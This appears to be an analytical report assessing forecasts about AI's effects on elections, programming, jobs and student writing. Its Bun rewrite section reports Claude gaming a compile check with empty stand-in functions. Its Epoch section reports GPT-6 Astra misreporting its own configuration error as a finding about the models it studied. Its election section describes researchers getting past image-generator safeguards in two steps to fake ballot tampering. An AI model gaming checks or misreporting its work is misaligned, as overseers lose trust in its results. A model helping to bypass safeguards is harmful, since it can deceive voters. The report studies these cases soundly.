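Kapoor and Narayanan argue that propagandists have always had enough fakes but lack an audience. AI makes content cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make people's attention easier to get. The people most likely to believe a fake already agree with its message and have little reason to examine it closely, so crude edits, old footage from unrelated events and even video game clips can work. Opponents are hard to convince however realistic the fake is, so additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

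They say the argument applies best to polarised countries where the race is close and the main parties can reach voters about equally well. It may not fit Indonesia as well, where campaigners used AI-generated cartoons to make Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, seem likeable. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the party Golkar also posted a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Prabowo won the presidency, but that does not show that the cartoons helped, and artists could have drawn them cheaply without AI. Still, this kind of image-making does not depend on viewers believing anything false.

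Simon and Altay support the case with general research on persuasion. Party loyalty, identity and social circles shape most votes long before a campaign message arrives. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 earlier field experiments and then ran nine of their own. In both sets, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

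These experiments are a good guide to the effects of fakes that work like advertisements, but a poorer guide to the effects of a false scandal that breaks the night before a vote or a chatbot that can answer a voter's objections.

Forecasts like Scott's predicted a large effect, so for 2024 that consequence counts as absent. Precautions probably do not explain its absence. Late in the US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions, but anyone those limits stopped could still have made a fake at little cost.

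### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

In 2024, campaign staff feared a backlash if they used AI, according to The American Prospect. By the US midterms of November 2026, many had lost that fear. The table shows how many AI-made or AI-enhanced ads researchers identified and how much campaigns spent on them. The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

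| Time of count | Ads identified | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

The October spending figure is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the number of ads is from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final total and puts it at more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. That implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so almost any serious use of AI would have produced a huge multiple. It is more informative to compare the total with spending on all political advertising, which had passed $7 billion for the 2026 cycle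 by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The identified AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 percent of that spending.

The true share is higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and federal law does not require a disclaimer. In September, 69 percent of the ads they had found lacked one. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the figure for AI campaign videos was above 70 percent in October. Part of the rise in the table could come from reporters and researchers looking harder as the election approached. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count, and Deck gives 90 percent for the whole campaign.

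The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Within several days, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads that used AI-generated content to mock him, according to PolitiFact. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes one in which a fake Talarico in a dress sang a parody of "Favorite Things". Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and these ads appeared months earlier.

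Other candidates used AI to flatter themselves. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator. Few viewers would mistake either for real footage. The number of AI-made ads therefore measures how widely campaigns adopted the technology but doesn't show how many voters they deceived.

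### Tests of chatbots and image generators

Anyone who wanted to deceive voters had capable tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers first presented six chatbots with false written claims about topics such as rigged voting machines and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors.

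The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool in the test produced convincing false content. Examples included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some safeguards were easy to get around. When the researchers asked the image and video generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots at their request.

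Not all companies improved their safeguards as the election approached. When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons rather than realistic fakes. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, now made one, though some of its text was garbled.

These tests show that fakes are easy to get, but not how many people asked for them, how many voters saw them or whether they changed anyone's vote.

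Evidence about votes is much thinner, and the effect of AI on the 2026 results is undetermined. Less than two weeks before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral impact was yet to be seen. The totals published since then measure spending, which reflects what campaigns expected to work or what they could make quickly. A study of consumers found that people were more likely to prefer ads made by humans (Greenwood, 2026, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*), but an attack ad that viewers dislike can still damage its target.

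### Effects too small to detect

An effect can be large enough to decide an election and still too small to measure. Suppose that half of a group of voters would support a candidate anyway. Researchers show a fake to n of them and nothing to another n. The standard error of the difference in support between the two groups is

SE = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n)

Researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times SE. For a shift of one percentage point, this requires an n of about 39,000, and for a tenth of a point, about 3.9 million. Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election by 537 votes, a margin far smaller than a tenth of a point.

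The lack of evidence therefore doesn't rule out that a fake changed the result of some close race in 2024. It is a stronger reason to doubt the upheaval that many people forecast, because vote swings of several points in one country after another would have been hard to miss.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Conversation may persuade people better than advertising does. In an experiment by Hause Lin and others, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points toward him. Kobi Hackenburg and others tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and reported in *Science* that chatbots were most persuasive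 when they filled their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Because these researchers assigned people to conversations at random, they can be confident that the chatbots caused the change in stated views. But they cannot say how many votes a campaign would gain, because the participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would have to persuade voters to start the conversation, and its opponents could use chatbots too.

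An audience is easier to reach through chatbots that people already consult, and some users of companion chatbots consult them when deciding how to vote. A campaign cannot easily control what such a chatbot tells them, but the company that runs it can. This risk depends on how a few widely used products behave, so it is reassuring that all six chatbots the Brennan Center tested rejected false claims about election fraud.

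AI can also help propagandists reach readers. Ahmed recounts that OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation in which people used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which gave the operation the audience that Kapoor and Narayanan consider hard to obtain. It is unknown whether readers believed the stories.

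Experiments with deepfakes are easy to misread. A Utah Valley University study found that fake media swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If real political ads hardly change votes, a fake that is only as persuasive will not change many either. But a fake can show a candidate committing a crime that never happened, so comparing similar real and fake clips may understate the harm a well-chosen fake could do.

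### Doubt about real footage

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt authentic recordings. A politician can dismiss a real but embarrassing video as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a real danger but leave it out of their study. In Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, experts worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. One person interviewed about the 2024 elections told Michigan Public that fakes had polluted the information people relied on until they "just started to give up".

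Counting deepfakes does not measure the harm done when politicians dismiss real recordings as fake, because voters only need to know that convincing fakes exist for such a denial to be plausible. Researchers could instead show people authentic footage every year and record how many believe it. Voters currently have little help in checking footage themselves. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-made media, even when they had generated it. Fakes might not be the cause of any measured fall in trust, since Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI in elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

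## Coding benchmarks, software work and productivity

Programming is easier to study than voting because anyone can run a piece of code and see whether it works. Researchers have therefore been able to build tests of AI from real programming jobs. The best known, *SWE-bench* (2023), contains 2,294 problems that human programmers had already solved in 12 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it.

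An AI system receives the bug report and the code from before the human fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other already passes on the old code, so a failure there means the change has broken something else. The benchmark counts the problem as solved only if the system's code passes every test.

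Claude 2, the best system in 2023, solved 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark understated what models could do, because some tests rejected correct fixes and some issue reports were too vague. It asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, kept 500, and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls the ability to complete software tasks a key part of the "Medium" risk level that the company's safety policy sets for models that act on their own.

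By February 2026 the best score on the new version was 80.9 percent, only six points higher than half a year before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

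That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the leading models would have almost no room left to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, which would leave more room.

Some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified were also in the models' training data, because its problems come from public projects and AI developers train models on public code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its human-written fix when given little more than the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

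SWE-bench Pro held up no better. In eight months the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the problems are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The 80.3 percent score is hard to reconcile with that estimate if "broken" means unsolvable, because the highest possible score would then be about 70 percent. Some tests were too lax and passed incomplete fixes, but reviewers gave this as the main fault in fewer than 10 percent of the problems. So models must also have passed some tests that required things the instructions left out, either by guessing well or by remembering the answer.

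### Forecasts about programmers

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to become more productive at first, since they would still have to decide what a program should do, but he thought AI would later take over that work too.

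The first deadline passed in September 2025. Amodei said the next month that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but for code in general it almost certainly missed its date. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of changes on GitHub that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at about 4 percent. That figure leaves out every other tool and code that people copied in by hand, so the true share was higher, but it was still far below 90 percent.

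A forecast of this kind predicts adoption, the third of the five steps from a test score to an effect, so even a correct one would be weak evidence about productivity. A programmer who lets AI write all the code and then spends the day correcting it may finish no sooner than before.

Other forecasts from that year are harder to score. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer, but nobody agreed on a test for this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same month that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, but the word "may" meant the forecast could hardly fail.

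Amodei made a bolder forecast in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. This forecast includes specific figures and a time limit, though "could" softens it too. The five years end in May 2030, so the outcome is not yet known.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

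The most useful forecasts came from a randomised trial, because the researchers collected them before measuring the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who worked on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the projects. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

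| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The experts' forecasts come from another version of the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The measured slowdown has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 39 percent, but even the lower end contradicts every forecast in the table. The best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

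The participants' experience may partly explain the result. People who have worked on a project for five years know where a fault is likely to be, so AI helps them less than it would help a newcomer. The sample was also small, with only sixteen people. But the trial did show that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed, since the participants still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

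METR, the evaluation group that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

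METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one said they avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

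The measured time saving is too low because of the missing tasks, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for them, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent.

Programmers themselves report far larger gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was asked. In retrospect, respondents estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to discount the survey.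 METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Some evidence does not depend on programmers' memories. Epoch AI looked at 7,524 accepted changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from April 2025 to June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This is hard to explain without a real gain in speed, unless the models' estimates are much too high or people submitted several days' work at once. The contributors also probably include some of the world's heaviest AI users.

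### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A possible reason for the slowdown in 2025 is that code can pass its tests and still need work. On a shared project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

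The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, the model scored 50 percent.

After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests would still have been rejected. Across five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes did not fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written by the project's standards. Anthropic's models improved in code quality over time, while GPT-5 was noticeably weaker in this respect.

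The comparison somewhat understates what the models can do, because they had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and newer models may not have them to the same degree. But anyone using AI in 2025 still had to review and correct its work, which the benchmark score didn't measure. As with radiologists, speeding up one part of the work saves limited time overall when the other parts take as long as before.

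### Bun's eleven-day rewrite

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and more than 22 million downloads a month. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

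Sumner is not neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5. But the estimate of a year is not unusually high for the software industry. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this delay because the old version hardly has time to change.

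The work went through four stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. For every copy that wrote code, two others reviewed the result, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. The Rust compiler, which refuses to build a program that breaks the language's rules, produced about 16,000 error messages. The copies of Claude divided these among themselves.
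4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six of the systems Bun supports.

The last two stages depended on automatic checks. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version just as they had on the Zig one. On one system they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Together, the tests and the old program defined in great detail what the new program had to do, and Claude could find out within minutes whether a change had worked. Translating a program that has thorough tests is therefore the same kind of problem as those that suited AlphaGo's successors.

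Claude also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When told to make the code compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. Users later ran into 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. One came from an instruction that Rust, unlike Zig, leaves out of the finished program. Sumner's team fixed all 19 and says the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one.

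Anthropic has shipped the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding traces of it in his own copy. This use is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because a fault in Bun would have affected very many users.

The rewrite's effect on jobs is less clear. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have attempted it and would have kept fixing faults one by one. No engineer lost a year's work to AI, because nobody would have paid for that work otherwise. Here, cheaper programming led to more programming, much as faster reports led doctors to order more scans.

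### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most office work has no equivalent of Bun's tests. To see how models perform without such tests, Epoch AI gave them jobs that its own staff do, such as designing charts, planning research and drafting short articles. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders scored each result against a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee.

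In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The paper points out that this does not mean AI could do 65 percent of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

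A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees.

A simple calculation shows why models can score highly yet automate so little work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each independently with probability p, it meets all ten with probability p¹⁰.

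| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real requirements are not independent. But they suggest that as the average score climbs steadily, the number of tasks a company can hand over completely may stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Well before that rise, an employee can save time by correcting a nearly finished draft, but a test of full automation does not measure that saving.

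Epoch's test is also biased toward showing failure. The researchers removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the researchers drop every task that models master, the test will only contain tasks that models cannot do, however much of the office's work AI does.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

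If AI is replacing programmers, beginners are the most likely to be affected first, because they get the simpler and better-defined tasks. The best-known evidence that this is happening comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who studied the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. In 2025 they reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The number of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

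The three economists compared young workers in exposed jobs with other workers at the same firm, so a company's general troubles cannot easily explain the gap. The gap also remained when they left out technology companies. These are good answers to the simplest objection, that the gap arose because technology firms overhired during the pandemic and then stopped hiring.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a firm short of money may cut trainees before experienced staff. Employment among young developers began to fall around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. More than two years later, much better tools were still slowing down the developers in METR's trial, so it is hard to believe that the tools of 2023 were good enough to replace many people.

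This argument has limits. The people in the trial were experts on their own projects, and a tool that hinders experts might still be able to do a beginner's exercises. Employers can also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, in which case AI would be a cause of the fall without having raised anyone's productivity.

The lack of a clear link in Denmark between the decline and firms' use of AI is stronger evidence against AI as the main cause. If AI were doing the beginners' work, the decline should be steeper at firms that use it, unless firms without AI were also holding back on hiring in anticipation, which the Danish data could not easily reveal. AI has plausibly contributed to the decline, but the case that it explains most of it is weak.

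### Output per hour

Economists usually look for a technology's effect in output per hour of work. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, several decades after companies bought their first computers. Hong and colleagues see a similar paradox now, with benchmark scores rising faster than AI's economic impact. They partly blame the benchmarks, because these favour easily graded tasks and developers sometimes train models with a particular test in mind.

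National figures would be a poor test of the coding forecasts even if those forecasts were right. When one group of workers becomes more productive, the direct effect on the economy is roughly the group's share of national income multiplied by its gain. Suppose programmers account for 2 percent of national income and AI doubles what they produce:

0.02 × 100% = 2%

A doubling of programmers' output over four years, far more than anything METR measured, would add about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since the Second World War, but that growth varies from year to year by much more than half a point, so the effect of the doubling could go almost unnoticed.

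Output statistics also miss some of the gain. Bun is free, so making it faster and more reliable adds nothing directly to measured output. Better software should eventually help the businesses that use it, but that depends on them changing how they work, which is the slow part of diffusion.

A rise in output per hour would be just as hard to interpret. It could come from AI in many occupations, heavy investment in equipment, or firms laying off their least productive workers. The figure could become informative if AI sped up a large share of all office work, because the effect would then be big enough to detect.

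### Absent, or one to two years late

In early 2025, AI did not produce the predicted speed-up, at least among experienced developers on projects they knew well. It has very probably sped up some kinds of work since then. Bun is the clearest case, and METR's participants were reluctant to give up AI for even half their tasks, which suggests that the benefit is more general. The predicted speed-up is better described as late than absent, although neither of METR's trials measured a time saving as large as the experts predicted.

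Another trial could settle the matter. The experts expected AI to cut the time per task by 38 or 39 percent. If a trial with the tools of late 2026 found a reduction of that size, they were right about the effect but one to two years too early. METR has suggested two designs that avoid some of the last trial's problems. Researchers could give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI. Or they could randomly assign developers to use AI for all their work or for none of it, though it may be hard to find developers who would accept working without AI.

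Comparing firms would give the best evidence about jobs. If AI is why firms are not hiring young programmers, hiring should fall most at the firms that use AI most, keep falling as models improve, and stay low when interest rates come down. If the pandemic and borrowing costs were to blame, hiring should recover whether or not a firm uses AI heavily. Such a recovery before 2030 would also be strong evidence against Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs.

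## Milestones whose predicted effects did arrive

Critics of AI forecasting tend to choose famous examples, and the forecasts about radiologists and the 2024 elections are famous partly because they failed. A list of ten failures could come from twelve forecasts or a thousand, so it cannot show how often forecasters are wrong. A fair count would score every forecast in a set collected before the results were known. Karger and colleagues have such a set, but its forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so they can't be scored yet.

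Some predicted effects of AI milestones have arrived. Jobs in translation and call centres have declined, students use chatbots for much of their writing, and research publishers have had to change their rules. For now, researchers can at least search for such successes as thoroughly as others have searched for failures. But neither set of cases can show how often predictions fail, because anyone who lists them already knows how they turned out.

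### Translators

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its software translated as well as professionals did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) asked bilingual people to score from 0 to 100 how accurately English translations conveyed the meaning of Chinese sentences. Some of the translations came from people and some from the software. The team defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

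That definition is fairly easy to meet. A test with few ratings can miss a real difference, and scores for single sentences don't measure whether a name or tone stays consistent through an article. The team also limited its claim to news in one pair of languages. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined similar claims from 2019, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) proposed ways to test them.

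The effect on jobs began years before Microsoft's announcement. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when the Google Translate app came out. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. In an article on Convoco's website, they estimated the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

AI translation at first slowed the profession's growth, and then the number of translators fell. The Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American employment is almost 20 percent below its peak and that their typical pay is now below the average for all workers.

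Clear forecasts that translation software would reduce demand for human translators are harder to find. In a 2024 survey, more than 75 percent of translators feared that generative AI would hurt their incomes, but by then the harm had already begun. Many had earlier been more dismissive. *Automation anxiety and translators*, a study of translators' blog and forum posts, found that most criticism of the software was about its limitations, and few objections came from a fear that it would outperform translators. The critics may have been right about the quality, but customers still bought less human translation.

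In the same study, most complaints about pay concerned how the translation business worked, with machine translation a secondary issue, and global competition was also pushing prices down. This is the best rival explanation, but a nationwide change in prices or business practices cannot easily explain why translators did worse in places where Google Translate was popular. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also checked their result with an instrumental variable, which is meant to isolate differences in adoption unrelated to local demand for translators. There is no similar comparison between places for the more recent 20 percent fall, so American firms may have caused part of it by hiring cheaper translators abroad.

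Llanos-Paredes and Frey note that the American translation industry grew about 10 percent between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, while its workers struggled. Consumer prices rose about 18 percent over the same years, so the industry shrank in real terms unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation.

Cheap translation created some new business. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Someone selling a used camera can put up with clumsy wording and would probably never have paid a translator.

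### Call centres

Sam Altman predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). Others were more cautious. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to decline between 2024 and 2034, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025). L.E.K. Consulting accepted in *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think*, written well before ChatGPT, that voice automation could transform the industry, but expected this to take longer than many people thought.

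Call-centre employment has begun to decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. In the workforce-data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

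In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. This makes a weak economy a less likely explanation for the decline. If call-centre employment would otherwise have kept pace with the other jobs, the true loss is larger than 5.3 percent.

Only 10.8 percent of call centre workers in these countries who change jobs go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

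Reports from the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seem to show employment growing instead. An industry association there said in June that staff numbers had risen 4 percent, or about 65,000 workers, to 1.68 million (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* gives a total of 2 million for 2025, nearly double the number in 2016, though that figure presumably includes more kinds of outsourced work.

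Both trends can be real. American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, and some of the work that still needs people may have moved to cheaper countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may be making labour easier to trade between countries by lowering language barriers. The Philippines may also be following the rest of the world after a delay. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's export revenue there is still rising but its job growth is slowing.

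Local causes also contribute to outsourcing job losses. Jamaica lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry association blames low productivity, a shortage of workers and a hurricane. An industry that wants to attract foreign clients has a reason to play down AI, but the hurricane did happen, and Revelio's global figure includes losses like these.

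Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* claims that the United States had about 2.6 million frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, already fewer than the Bureau had projected for 2034. This is weak evidence, because Simple AI sells AI to call centres and compares the Bureau's projection with another organisation's count, which may cover different jobs.

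A 5.3 percent fall is small given the potential savings. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the website LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. But callers strongly prefer people, and some companies that dismissed their staff soon rehired them. The Bureau's forecast of a decline is coming true so far. Altman's forecast of "totally gone" can't be judged yet because he gave no date, and at the present rate it would take decades.

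### Student essays

The most specific early forecast about student writing appeared within a week of ChatGPT's release. In *The College Essay Is Dead*, Marche (2022) expected universities to take ten years to respond to the technology. Students would need two years to work out how to use it, professors three more to realise that students were using it, and administrators another five to decide what to do.

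Student use of ChatGPT spread roughly on this schedule. In May 2025, two and a half years after the article, Longreads (2025) summarised a magazine investigation by James D. Walsh into what it called "ubiquitous" use of ChatGPT at American colleges. One student had a chatbot outline an essay, down to the topic sentences and bullet points, and then filled in the rest.

Professors noticed much sooner than Marche expected. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto wrote in the week of ChatGPT's release that teachers could no longer set take-home exams or homework. Sarofian-Butin (2023), in *Higher education must wrestle harder to escape ChatGPT’s death grip*, predicted that the autumn semester of 2023 would be the tipping point. But *Collections* (2023), a February blog post, argued that ChatGPT was, or ought to be, "basically useless" for college assignments. However, many students wanted only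 a passing essay, which a chatbot can write even if it cannot write a good one.

Surveys show that many students use chatbots, but they measure cheating poorly. Winsome Marketing's *Has AI Replaced College Writing?* repeats survey findings that 47.3 percent of Cambridge students use chatbots for their degree work and that 89 percent of students use ChatGPT for homework. The gap suggests that results depend heavily on who is asked and how. Neither figure separates students who ask a chatbot for an explanation from those who hand in an essay it wrote.

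It is also unclear how much total cheating has risen. Some students already copied essays or paid other people to write them, and may simply have switched to AI. To measure the change, researchers would have to ask the same questions about every kind of cheating before and after 2022.

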